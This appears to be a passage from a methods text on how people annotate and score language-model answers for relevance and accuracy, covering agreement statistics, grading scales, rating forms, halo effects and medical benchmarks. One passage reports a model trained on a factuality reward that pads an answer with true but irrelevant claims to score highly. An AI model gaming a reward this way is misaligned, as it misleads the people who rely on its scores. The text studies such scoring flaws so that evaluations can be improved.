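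Counting characters can therefore exaggerate disagreement. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), which analyses the same image data, found that 80% to 86% of the characters highlighted as errors were marked by only one of the three annotators. Some annotators had included correct details about a wrongly identified object, which is a boundary problem. Others had marked true general knowledge that the image couldn't confirm, which is a disagreement about what counts as an error. Clearer examples of where a marked span should end would help only with the boundary problem.

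Tests of automatic detectors have the same difficulty. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector's spans overlapped with 74.9% of the 10,066 spans people marked, though often with very different boundaries. The researchers examined the spans it missed entirely and attributed 64% of them to mistakes in the human labels. A score based on exact boundaries would have counted all of these against the detector.

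## Judging relevance: definitions, grades and importance

The share of correct claims gives every claim in an answer equal weight. If a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, a wrong year lowers the score as much as a wrong remark about the paint. To distinguish these mistakes, annotators have to judge relevance as well as truth. Researchers who test search engines have collected relevance judgements for more than half a century, and much of what they learned about judging documents also applies to the claims in a model's answer.

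### On the topic, an answer, or useful

Suppose a wheelchair user searches for "how to get up the Eiffel Tower" and gets three passages, all invented here:

| Passage | On the topic? | Answers the question? | Useful to this person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower was the centrepiece of the 1889 World's Fair." | Yes | No | No |
| "Visitors can climb the stairs to the second floor." | Yes | Yes | No |
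| "Lifts with room for wheelchairs run to the second floor." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three, two or one of the passages are relevant, depending on the definition. Usefulness isn't always the strictest definition, because a passage that doesn't mention the tower might still help this person if it describes a nearby viewpoint with step-free access.

An annotator can use the query and the passage to judge whether the passage is on topic, but its usefulness also depends on who is asking and why. *TRUE* (Dewan, Liu and Shah, 2025) defines usefulness as whether a passage would help the user reach their goal or stop searching. An annotator who sees only the query and the passage has to guess that goal, and two annotators may guess differently.

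In *Opening the Black Box of 'Relevance'*, Cuadra and Katter (1967) studied this guesswork. They called a judge's unstated assumptions about what the documents are for "implicit use orientations", and looked at when one person can accurately adopt another's. They also warned that researchers had been taking relevance judgements at face value, although they might be unreliable and change with the conditions under which people made them. The practical lesson for a protocol designer is to state the intended use, so that annotators don't each assume their own.

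Without such a statement, annotators can interpret the same query differently. For *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) had four auditors from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts judge legal documents against 46 search queries. The auditors chose between "relevant" (the document answers the query directly and sufficiently), "partially relevant" (it covers the subject but not well enough) and "irrelevant". They knew the collection well, but nobody told them what the person searching wanted. One query was just "rules of procedure". The court and its training institute each have such rules, and later documents amend both. One auditor might accept all of these documents, while another might reject those about the institute.

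The auditors who judged a document all chose the same label in 54% of 812 cases, but in most of those the label was "irrelevant". At least one auditor judged the document relevant or partially relevant in 452 cases, and in only 77 of these did they all choose the same label. In 150 cases, one auditor chose "relevant" and another "irrelevant".

Fernandes and colleagues withheld the searcher's intent partly because a real search engine doesn't have access to it either. This is reasonable for testing how a system handles ambiguous queries, but it also means that some of the disagreement is about the query rather than the document. A sentence describing the searcher's need, such as "The searcher wants the court's current rules, not amendments", would reduce this disagreement.

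### Whether the judge has to be the person who asked

If relevance depends on a person's needs, someone else may judge it badly. *The Effectiveness of Non-User Relevance Assessments* (1967) described this problem for librarians. Many information services had subject experts screen documents before passing them on, assuming that experts could judge relevance accurately, but much of the research suggested that only the user could.

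Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared three groups of judges in *Relevance Assessment*: task experts who had written the search topics, task experts who had not, and people who had neither written the topics nor had expertise in the task. Agreement between the groups was low, and the choice of group produced small but consistent differences in search systems' scores and rankings. The researchers concluded that the third group may not be an adequate substitute for the topic writers.

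Annotators of model output are usually in one of the two weaker positions, because they rarely wrote the prompts they are judging. A developer can give them some of the missing information by asking users, when they submit a prompt, to describe what they need.

### When disagreement leaves the ranking intact

Search researchers have tolerated low agreement between assessors because they mainly use relevance labels to rank systems. Voorhees tested whether disagreement changes those rankings in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000). Pairs of TREC assessors typically agreed on fewer than half of the documents that either had called relevant, but the systems ranked in nearly the same order whichever assessor's labels she used.

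For example, suppose three systems return ten passages each. A strict assessor accepts only passages that answer the question, while a lenient one also accepts nine that are merely on the topic. The table shows the number of passages accepted under two possible splits of those nine among the systems.

| System | Strict assessor | Lenient assessor, extras spread evenly | Lenient assessor, extras mostly from C |
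|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 9 |

In both cases, the assessors disagree on 9 of the 30 passages. If the extras are spread evenly across the systems, the order stays A, B, C. If most come from C, perhaps because C tends to return background material, C moves from last place to first. The ranking is stable only if the disagreement affects all the systems about equally.

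Researchers usually measure this stability with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

With an even spread, all three pairs keep their order and tau is 1. When C benefits, only the pair A and B does, so tau is (1 − 2) / 3, or about −0.33. According to Fernandes and colleagues, Voorhees treats rankings as equivalent in practice if tau is at least 0.9, and as noticeably different if it is below 0.8.

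Fernandes and colleagues ranked 15 search systems using each auditor's labels alone and compared each ranking with one based on the average of all four. One auditor tended to agree least with the others, but the rankings from this auditor's labels still correlated strongly with the averaged ones, with a tau of 0.85 to 0.92 depending on how the systems were scored. Another auditor belonged to the pair that agreed most (a weighted kappa of 0.73), yet this auditor's labels produced a tau of only 0.16 when the score was the share of relevant documents that a system placed in its top ten. Agreement on labels was therefore a poor guide to whether an auditor's labels would reproduce the averaged ranking.

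The figure is low partly because this auditor left 99 of the 812 query-document pairs unjudged. Each query had only about six or seven relevant documents, so a few gaps could change a system's score considerably. The same auditor's tau was 0.79 with a score based on how high the first relevant document appeared. All these figures are somewhat inflated, because each auditor's votes were part of the average used for comparison.

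Rankings are also less stable when the systems are close. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) cites an experiment with automatic judgements in which tau fell to about 0.51 among the 20 best systems. Researchers often want to know which of several good systems is best, so a high tau across good and bad systems together may not reassure them much.

Systems can keep the same ranking across assessors even when their scores change. In the example, system A's share of relevant passages is 60% or 90%, depending on the assessor. Anyone who reports that share, trains a model on the labels or uses them to filter out irrelevant claims needs the individual labels to be right.

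### What the grades mean

A graded scale can record some distinctions that a yes-or-no label loses, but scales differ in what they measure. The table paraphrases three scales. TREC's Deep Learning track tested searches for short passages. The 2025 track described by Upadhyay and colleagues used longer requests, which the organisers divided into sub-topics. "Needs Met" comes from Google's guidelines for the people who rate its search results.

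| TREC Deep Learning | TREC 2025 | Google "Needs Met" |
|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing to do with the query | 0: unrelated to the request | Fails to Meet: nearly all users would want other results |
| 1: related, but doesn't answer it | 1: general information only | Slightly Meets: helps few users, or has only a weak connection |
| 2: gives some answer, perhaps unclear or buried | 2: covers one sub-topic | Moderately Meets: helps many users, or helps some a great deal |
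| 3: devoted to the query, with the exact answer | 3: covers two or three sub-topics | Highly Meets: very helpful to most users, though some would want more |
| | 4: covers four or more sub-topics | Fully Meets: nearly all users would need nothing else |

The Deep Learning grades describe how well a passage answers a question. Needs Met measures usefulness to users in general, so the passage about the stairs could earn a good grade even though it doesn't help the wheelchair user.

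The 2025 TREC grades reward breadth. One request, on the impact of sport on society, including pay, inclusion and business, had nine sub-topics. A passage that touched on scholarships, racial integration and the business side of sport received a 4. A thorough account of only athletes' pay would get a 2, although it might be more useful to someone writing about pay. The scale suits the track's purpose of finding material for a long answer, but would be a poor way to judge a reply to a narrow question.

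Upadhyay and colleagues also compared automatic grades with those of human assessors on 22 requests. The best runs had an "agreement fraction" of 0.30 to 0.34. The organisers list Cohen's kappa separately, and where they reported it for these runs, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.21.

The fraction doesn't seem to be the share of identical grades either. One GPT-4.1 run had a fraction of 0.21 and a kappa of 0.19. If 21% of its grades had matched the assessors', that kappa would imply chance agreement of about 2%, but two people who use five grades equally often will agree by chance 20% of the time. Upadhyay and colleagues mention counting "pairwise agreement, ties, and disagreements", so the fraction may be the share of document pairs that the model and the assessor put in the same order. The remaining pairs would then include both ties and disagreements. Kappa is easier to interpret, and the best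 run's kappa of 0.21 is low.

Differences in the instructions may explain some of the low agreement between models and human assessors on single documents. The organisers' prompt told language models to deduct one or two grades for irrelevant material, but their description of the human scale doesn't include this rule. In one of their examples, a passage about sport and society ends with an advertisement for an essay-writing service. It received a 2, but a model that followed the prompt literally could have given it a 1. Despite the low agreement, a group of models ranked the search systems much as the human assessors did.

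### Merging grades into two

Researchers often merge the grades on a relevance scale into "relevant" and "not relevant". Suppose two annotators grade 100 passages from 0 to 3 and give the same grade to 60. They split between 0 and 1 on 15 passages, between 2 and 3 on another 15, and between 1 and 2 on the remaining 10. If 0 and 1 become "not relevant" and 2 and 3 become "relevant", the annotators disagree only on the last 10, and agreement rises from 60% to 90%.

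Merging grades can't lower the raw percentage agreement, because labels that matched before still match. But kappa can fall, because chance agreement also rises. Dewan and colleagues calculated kappa between human labels and labels from a language model that graded documents against a rubric. The slash shows where they divided the scale.

| Test set | Four grades | 0 / 1–3 | 0–1 / 2–3 | 0–2 / 3 |
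|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC Deep Learning 2019 | 0.251 | 0.382 | 0.456 | 0.274 |
| TREC Deep Learning 2020 | 0.219 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.315 |
| LLMJudge | 0.197 | 0.321 | 0.386 | 0.238 |
| QRef (usefulness) | 0.119 | 0.079 | 0.245 | 0.220 |

Dividing the scale in the middle gave the highest or joint-highest kappa on every test set. On QRef, separating 0 from all other grades lowered kappa. These figures measure agreement between a model and people, so agreement between two human annotators could change by different amounts.

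The cutoff used to turn grades into a yes-or-no judgement determines what "relevant" means. On the Deep Learning scale, a passage graded above 0 is on the topic, but only a passage graded 2 or higher gives an answer. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, follow TREC's recommendation and divide between 1 and 2, which makes 27% of the 2019 judgements and 15% of the 2020 judgements "relevant". Counting every grade above 0 would raise these shares to 44% and 32%.

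A researcher who reports merged labels should therefore say where the cutoff was. Keeping the original grades is also worthwhile because it lets other people merge them differently.

### Main, Sub and Irrelevant claims

The same distinctions apply to the claims within a model's answer. In JSFactCheckBench, Niwa and colleagues had annotators label each claim's importance to the question as well as its truth. The examples in the table are replies to "What is the capital of Japan?"

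| Label | Test | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Would the claim stand alone as a full or partial answer? | "It is Tokyo." | 25.2% |
| Sub | Does it concern the subject without giving what the question asked for? | "It became the capital in 1869." | 65.3% |
| Irrelevant | Is it unrelated to the question's topic or purpose? | "Osaka is famous for its food culture." | 9.4% |

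A Main claim doesn't have to be correct. The wrong answer "It is Kyoto" would be Main, and so is "I do not know" under the guidelines, because it responds directly to the question. Annotators can apply the test easily by imagining the claim as the whole reply. A majority vote settled nearly all the importance labels, and when two other people relabelled 50 claims, both their labels matched the original on 96% of them.

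The test identifies claims that answer the question, which are not always the most useful ones. For the question "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?", the guidelines assign the label Sub to a claim that the hospital may charge for treatment. Someone worried about the bill might care more about that claim than about the answer. A warning about a dangerous drug interaction could also be Sub if the user asked only about the dose. Teams that care about harm would need a separate label for it.

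Niwa and colleagues used these labels to see where automatic fact-checkers went wrong. They gave six language models each claim, along with text from the page the annotators had relied on, and measured how often the models chose the human label.

| Model | All claims | Main | Sub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 64.8% | 56.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 74.1% | 69.7% | 75.4% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 74.1% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
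| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 69.9% | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.1% | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 67.0% | 77.0% |

All six models were less accurate on Main claims than on Sub claims, although the gap was statistically significant for only three: Llama-3.1-Swallow, Mistral-Nemo-Ja and Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy but did worse on Main claims than the three models just behind it. Main claims had less effect on overall accuracy because Sub claims outnumbered them by about 2.5 to 1.

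The proportions of supported, refuted and undecided claims were nearly the same in both groups, so they don't explain the gap. The gap may exist because the questions came from misleading social media posts, so the Main claims dealt with the disputed point, while many Sub claims were probably ordinary background. If so, the gap might be smaller for everyday questions.

### Giving important claims more weight

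Wanner and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* that factuality scores should reflect each claim's importance. They altered models' answers slightly so that key information was false or missing, and found that existing scores often barely changed. They proposed scores that account for each claim's relevance and importance to the query.

A simple version of the idea multiplies each claim by a weight:

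weighted score = total weight of the supported claims / total weight of all claims

For example, an answer might have one Main claim with a weight of 4 and four Sub claims with a weight of 1 each. These weights are invented.

| What is wrong | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| The Main claim | 4/5 = 80% | 4/8 = 50% |
| One Sub claim | 4/5 = 80% | 7/8 = 88% |

The weighted score separates the two answers, but the size of the difference depends on the chosen weight. Reporting accuracy separately for Main and Sub claims, as Niwa and colleagues did, avoids that choice and gives readers more information.

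Neither method detects that a response fails to answer the question if annotators label only the claims it contains. A response made up entirely of true Sub claims would score 100%. To address this, the TREC organisers start from a list of facts that a good response should contain. They mark each fact as "vital" or "okay", and one of their scores is the share of vital facts that the response fully expresses. When human assessors edited the list and checked the responses themselves, the best system they assessed scored 0.39. Such a list takes work to prepare, but for a narrow question it may need only one entry.

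### Why annotators should treat the claim as true

An answer can also score well by making true claims about something else. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes a model trained with a reward for supported claims. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The reply scored 0.93 for factuality and zero for relevance, but relevance had so little weight that the total reward was still high.

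To keep such filler from raising scores, the researchers had a language model label each claim's relevance and gave no credit for irrelevant ones. Precision, the share of claims that earned credit, fell by 4 to 7 percentage points for biographies and by 11 to 15 for a set of general instructions, excluding one system that gave very short answers.

The size of the fall depends on whether the relevance labels were right. To check them, two of the study's authors audited a sample of 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. For a biography, they counted any fact about the person's life, family, education or work as relevant. They counted claims mainly about another person or place as irrelevant, along with details the prompt hadn't asked for. When unsure, they had to choose "irrelevant".

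The annotators agreed on 84% of the claims that both had labelled for relevance, with a kappa of 0.54. Within that agreed set, they confirmed 99% of the model's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones, even though the rule for doubtful cases favoured "irrelevant". Because they rejected so many of the "irrelevant" labels, the true fall in precision is probably smaller than the one reported. The 99% and 55% figures exclude the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

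The annotators made these judgements "treating the claim as true". This instruction matters when a reply is false but gives the kind of information the user wanted, such as "1899" in answer to a question about when the Eiffel Tower opened.

Marking a relevant false claim as irrelevant could make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose an answer has eight true claims and two false ones, all relevant. Its accuracy is 80%. If annotators mark the two false claims as irrelevant and the researcher drops irrelevant claims before calculating the score, accuracy rises to 100%.

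Some definitions of relevance make this mistake likely. The rubric in Dewan and colleagues' study includes accuracy among the criteria for a passage's relevance grade, so a passage can get a low grade for being off-topic or for being wrong. A single grade like this may be adequate for ranking search results, but a developer can't tell from it which problem to fix.

The audit didn't include a version without the instruction, so it can't show how much difference the wording made. The instruction can't stop annotators' opinion of one quality from influencing their rating of another on the same form. But it tells annotators how to handle a false claim that answers the question, which the word "relevant" alone doesn't make clear.

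Annotators also need a rule for background information that is true but wasn't requested. JSFactCheckBench labels "It became the capital in 1869" as Sub, but the same claim could be irrelevant under the audit's rule about unrequested details. Nearly two-thirds of the claims in JSFactCheckBench were Sub, so two studies using these different rules could report very different shares of irrelevant claims for the same answers.

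## Rating forms: scales, rankings and separate criteria

The design of a rating form limits what a researcher can learn from annotators' judgements. Two people with the same opinion of an answer may seem to disagree because one never gives the top score. If the form asks only for an overall score, the researcher can't tell whether a low score was for a false date or an irrelevant paragraph.

### Ratings, rankings and best-worst choices

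A Likert rating is a point on an ordered scale, such as one from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). In a ranking, annotators put several outputs for the same input in order. Best-worst scaling is a shortened ranking in which they pick only the best and the worst of a small set. With four outputs, those two choices determine five of the six pairwise comparisons, because the best is better than the other three and the worst is also worse than the two in the middle.

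Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, reviewed 95 human evaluations from summarization papers published between 2017 and 2019. Of these, 43 used Likert ratings, the most common format, and 32 used some kind of ranking.

Suppose three annotators see four answers to "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" and each pick the most and least accurate. A common way to score an answer is to take the number of times it was picked as most accurate, subtract the number of times it was picked as least accurate, then divide the result by the number of times annotators saw it.

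| Answer | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "1889" | 2 | 0 | +0.67 |
| B: "1889, for the World's Fair in Paris" | 1 | 0 | +0.33 |
| C: "1889, and it was the world's tallest structure until 1931" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: "1899" | 0 | 3 | −1 |

D is rightly last, but the other scores are misleading. A and B are both entirely accurate, so the annotators had no good reason to prefer either, yet A scores twice as high. C contains an error, but the gap between B and C is no larger than the gap between A and B. The scores also depend on the other answers in the set. If C were compared with three answers as bad as D, it would be the best and could score +1.

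With a rating scale, annotators can give two answers the same mark, and an answer's mark doesn't depend on the other answers. But annotators have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4, and they may disagree.

### Two tests of ratings against rankings

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, compared rating formats for factual consistency, meaning faithfulness to the article. They took 100 articles from each of two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and used the same four systems to summarise each one. Three crowdworkers judged each summary in each format.

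The study used two measures of reliability. Krippendorff's alpha shows how well annotators agreed on individual summaries. Split-half reliability divides the annotations into two independent groups and correlates the system scores from the two groups. A correlation near 1 suggests that a repeat of the study would produce similar system scores.

| Format | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
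|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Ten-point rating | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst, weighted | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

On CNN/DailyMail, five-point ratings were a poor way to compare the systems. Many summaries got a 4 or 5, and the systems' average ratings ranged only from 3.86 to 4.02. Best-worst scaling was much more reliable, probably because annotators had to choose between summaries they would otherwise have rated the same. On XSum, where the averages ranged from 2.79 to 3.43, the two formats were about equally reliable.

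Tang and colleagues then tried to improve both formats. Extending the scale to ten points raised all four of its reliability figures, though only slightly for system scores. In a weighted version of best-worst scaling, annotators also rated the gap between the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale, so that a narrow win could count for less than a clear one. This version had the highest alpha on both datasets.

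The split-half figures are less precise than they look. Each is a correlation between two sets of only four system scores, and one weak system can make such a correlation high. On XSum, the weakest system's average was half a point below the next lowest. Each person could judge only a few articles, so the formats had mostly different annotators, and some of the differences between formats may be due to the annotators.

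Individual ratings were also unstable. When 43 workers repeated 860 of their annotations a week later, their ratings on the five-point scale changed by 0.92 points on average, almost six times the gap between the best and worst systems on CNN/DailyMail.

Steen and Markert found that whether rating or ranking works better depends on the quality being judged. They used 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with summaries by four systems and a reference summary. For each quality and format, 60 crowdworkers either rated the five summaries on a seven-point scale or ranked them.

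| Quality | Format | Alpha | Split-half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Rating | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence | Ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | Rating | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition | Ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Ranking was more reliable than rating for coherence and took less annotator time to reach a stable result. Rating was more reliable for repetition. Most summaries had no repetition and earned the top mark, but the ranking form didn't allow ties, so annotators had to rank equally good summaries against each other. Several complained that this was difficult.

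In both studies, many summaries scored near the top of the scale. Forcing annotators to choose between summaries helped with factual consistency, probably because there were small but real differences that the ratings did not show. It did harm with repetition, probably because many of the summaries without repetition were truly tied. Researchers seldom know in advance whether summaries with similar ratings really differ. Allowing ties is a sensible precaution, since annotators can still choose when they see a difference.

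The systems in these experiments date from 2017 to 2020, and better models may produce ties more often. There is a sign of this in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), where clinicians had to pick the best and worst of three to five notes that versions of an AI system had written about the same consultation. One clinician described having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference".

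Rankings also don't show whether an answer is factually accurate, because the best of four answers may still be false. Developers who only want to know which system is better can use rankings, but to measure an error rate, annotators must judge each output separately. A compromise is to show annotators two outputs side by side and have them rate each one, so they can compare the outputs without having to pick a winner.

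### One overall score or separate questions

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used this side-by-side format to find out what an overall score measures. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts, mostly written by models, from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought mattered. A different group answered yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error in the same texts, including false statements, irrelevant content and misrepresentation of the request.

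The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most. False statements and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less, so a model that answered confidently and wrongly could outscore one that declined. An overall score is therefore a poor substitute for a factuality label, even when annotators can take factuality into account.

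Separate questions also let researchers measure how reliable each judgement is. On Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, annotators' agreement was 0.94 on whether the model had refused and 0.64 on whether it had made a factual error. Annotators can recognise a refusal by reading the response, but finding a factual error takes research.

Using different groups for the overall score and the error questions was a good choice. If the same people had done both, a checklist of errors might have made them give factual mistakes more weight in the overall score.

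### The halo effect

Even when a form asks about each criterion separately, an annotator's impression of one quality can influence their scores for others. This is called the halo effect. For example, an annotator who finds an answer badly organised may be more inclined to believe that it contains false statements.

Hosking and colleagues tested for this by sometimes showing annotators a response that the model had written for a different request. Such a response is irrelevant, but it should be no less accurate and no more likely to contradict itself. Annotators marked it down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions.

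Another possible explanation for the result on factual errors is that some annotators took the request into account when judging facts, despite instructions not to. Some of the requests were for product descriptions. If the request is about a lamp and the response describes a kettle, "it holds 1.7 litres" is true of the kettle but false of the lamp. Self-contradiction is better evidence of a halo, because whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the request.

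### Why confident answers seem more accurate

Tone can also affect factuality judgements. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly, while other instructions asked for complex or simple language. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 of the outputs, and the researchers labelled 300 examples themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true error rate.

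Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive responses. They found more errors in cautious responses than in responses written without an instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer, so the crowdworkers' labels would have penalised the more accurate answers. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they probably contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

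These comparisons leave out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% when the model had to be cautious. Complex language didn't noticeably change how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported, and neither assertiveness nor complexity had much effect on their relevance judgements.

The main weakness is that the supposedly true labels came from the researchers, who knew the hypothesis. The models are also old. The largest had 52 billion parameters, and current models make errors that are harder to find. But harder-to-find errors could make the problem worse, since annotators who can't easily check a statement have more reason to rely on how it sounds.

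Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). A confident tone may have raised the scores, or better answers may sound more confident. If tone did raise the scores, training a model on them would teach it to sound confident whether or not it was right.

### Written anchors and "not applicable"

An anchor is a written description of what a point on the scale means. For the medical benchmark *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) wrote anchors for every criterion on their form. Six physicians used it to judge second opinions that language models had written about difficult published cases. The anchors for factual accuracy, shortened here, were:

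| Score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | A fabricated or distorted fact could change the diagnosis, the assessment of risk or the treatment |
| 1 | Several errors, or one important unsupported interpretation |
| 2 | The main facts are right, with minor inaccuracies or incomplete references to sources |
| 3 | All important facts are accurate, their sources are clear, and the report separates hypotheses from facts |

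These descriptions are more useful than "poor" and "excellent", because two physicians who find the same invented test result know that it calls for a 0. Under the form's rule for doubtful cases, a physician who hesitates between two scores should give the lower one if the flaw could affect the diagnosis, the risk to the patient or the treatment.

However, the anchors combine several qualities. A fully accurate report with unclear sources meets only part of the description for a 3, and physicians may differ on how much to lower its score. Rating accuracy and sourcing as separate criteria would remove the problem.

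Another rule deliberately links the criteria. If the model invents an important fact and bases its diagnosis on it, the physician must give 0 for factual accuracy and no more than 1 for the diagnosis. This prevents good writing from offsetting a dangerous invention. It also makes the scores rise and fall together, much as a halo effect would, so a researcher can't use their correlation to tell whether the physicians judged each criterion separately.

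Bokov and colleagues' rating form shows why annotators need a "not applicable" option. Physicians scored three parts of each case on the same eight criteria, one of which was the quality of the final conclusion. When they scored the first part, the model's reasoning, they were instructed to leave out the section headed "Final conclusion". They could mark a field "non-evaluable" where the rubric allowed it, but the instructions' closing checklist requires a number from 0 to 3 in every cell. A physician who followed the checklist would have had to score the conclusion they had been told to ignore. The language model that later used the same rubric skipped the final conclusion criterion for the reasoning part.

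Comments can reveal such problems if they are specific. Under the instructions, physicians must explain any score of 0 or 1, and remarks like "many errors" are not acceptable. An acceptable comment names the invented blood test and the conclusion based on it. Requiring comments only for low scores saves time, but a tired annotator may choose 2 to avoid writing one.

Bokov and colleagues compared their automatic judge's scores with the physicians' scores on each criterion. On validation cases, the judge's average error was 0.50 points for the treatment plan and 0.63 for factual accuracy, but 1.67 for the final conclusion, which is more than half the scale. The final conclusion criterion covered clarity, agreement with the known diagnosis, support from the evidence and suitable caution. Combining these four qualities in one score may have made the criterion harder to apply, although these figures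 don't measure how well physicians would agree with each other.

### A sample form for accuracy and relevance

Annotators use the form below to judge one claim from a model's answer. They see the question, the full answer and the claim, and complete the lines in order.

| Line | Options | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can you tell what the claim means? | Yes; no (stop here) | Nobody can check a claim they don't understand, and guesses would look like real labels |
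| 2. If the claim were true, would it help answer the question? | Answers it; background; unrelated | The wording keeps relevance separate from truth |
| 3. Could evidence settle the claim? | Yes; no (go to line 7) | This is the "not applicable" option, and it keeps opinions out of "not enough information" |
| 4. What does the evidence show? Ignore how confident the claim sounds. | Supported; refuted; not enough information | A single claim rarely needs a scale, and three defined labels are easier to apply than five points |
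| 5. Paste the passage that decided your answer. If nothing did, list the pages you read. | Link and text | Annotators have to look something up, and a reviewer can check what they found |
| 6. If the claim is refuted, mark the words that need to change. | Marked words | Two people who chose "refuted" may have found different errors |
| 7. Did two options seem equally right, or none? | Optional comment | Comments here point to gaps in the labels, and most claims won't need one |

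For the question about the opening date, an annotator might label "It was the tallest structure in the world until 1931" as background on line 2 and refuted on line 4. They would paste a passage about the Chrysler Building and mark "1931".

Annotators judge relevance before they see the evidence, and the software should lock that answer once they move on. Otherwise, someone who learns that a claim is false might go back and rate it irrelevant.

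A reminder like the one on line 4 may do little by itself, and Hosking and colleagues didn't test one. Line 5 is probably the better protection against a confident tone because it requires a passage that proves the claim, however persuasive the claim sounds. This takes more time, especially when annotators have to search for the passage themselves.

The form has no line for overall quality. A researcher can calculate accuracy and relevance rates from the answers, and can ask other annotators which response they prefer.

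### Yes-or-no criteria written for each case

The sample form has the same questions for every claim. Several medical benchmarks instead use a separate list of yes-or-no criteria for each case. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be "The response tells the user to call an ambulance if the pain spreads to the arm". Annotators check whether the response meets each criterion and don't have to decide for themselves what a good answer would contain.

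*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for 2,500 Chinese medical cases, with 30 criteria for each. About 42% of the criteria apply to only one case, while others, such as checks on communication and safety, recur across many. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) has 3,130 criteria for 282 questions that patients and carers sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. A response earns all of a criterion's points or none, and some criteria deduct points for misleading content.

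Even with such specific questions, doctors agree only moderately. The table also includes HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Its criteria in this comparison each apply to many conversations. The kappas for the first two benchmarks are rough estimates from the published agreement and the share of criteria that doctors marked as met.

| Benchmark | Judges compared | Published agreement | Kappa |
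|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Usually two physicians per decision | Same verdict in 77.5% of cases | About 0.37 |
| ClinConsensus | Two groups of physicians, 82,500 decisions | Macro-F1 of 0.71 to 0.84, average 0.77 | About 0.54 |
| PanCanBench | Two oncology fellows, 424 criteria | Kappa of 0.518 | 0.52 |

Macro-F1, calculated here by treating one group's labels as correct, isn't corrected for chance. Physicians marked about half of the ClinConsensus criteria as met, so random answers would score around 0.5, and 0.77 is only about 0.27 above that.

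Agreement between physicians in ClinConsensus also varied by the model they were judging, from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2. Zheng and colleagues found that disagreements often involved plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. One physician might accept a strong hint where another would require an explicit statement. But the number of annotators differed between models, so some of the variation may be due to the annotators.

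A rule about implied content would probably help here. For example, a criterion could count as met only if the annotator can point to the words that meet it.

Lists of criteria are better at measuring what an answer includes than whether everything in it is true. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a small Llama model that described the chemotherapy drug Abraxane as a targeted therapy. No list can cover every such mistake, so they checked for factual errors separately, claim by claim. In that check, OpenAI's o3 made factual errors more often than the other GPT-family models, even though it had the highest score on the criteria, 82.3%.

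### Where the physicians disagreed in HealthBench

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. Each case paired one response with one criterion, and in 94% of cases exactly two physicians judged whether the response met the criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

The researchers estimated how much of the variation in the labels was associated with each source:

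| Source | Share of the variation in labels |
|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 2.4% |
| Which criterion they applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else, including the individual case | 81.8% |

The 81.8% includes differences between responses that plainly met a criterion and responses that plainly didn't, even when both physicians agreed about them. It is therefore not the share of disagreement caused by difficult cases.

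A rough calculation separates the two. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance of two labels is 0.5 when they differ and 0 when they match. With disagreement in 22.5% of cases, the average variance within a case is

0.225 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11

The total variance of the labels was 0.18. So about 60% of it came from physicians disagreeing about the same response and criterion, and about 40% came from differences that they agreed on.

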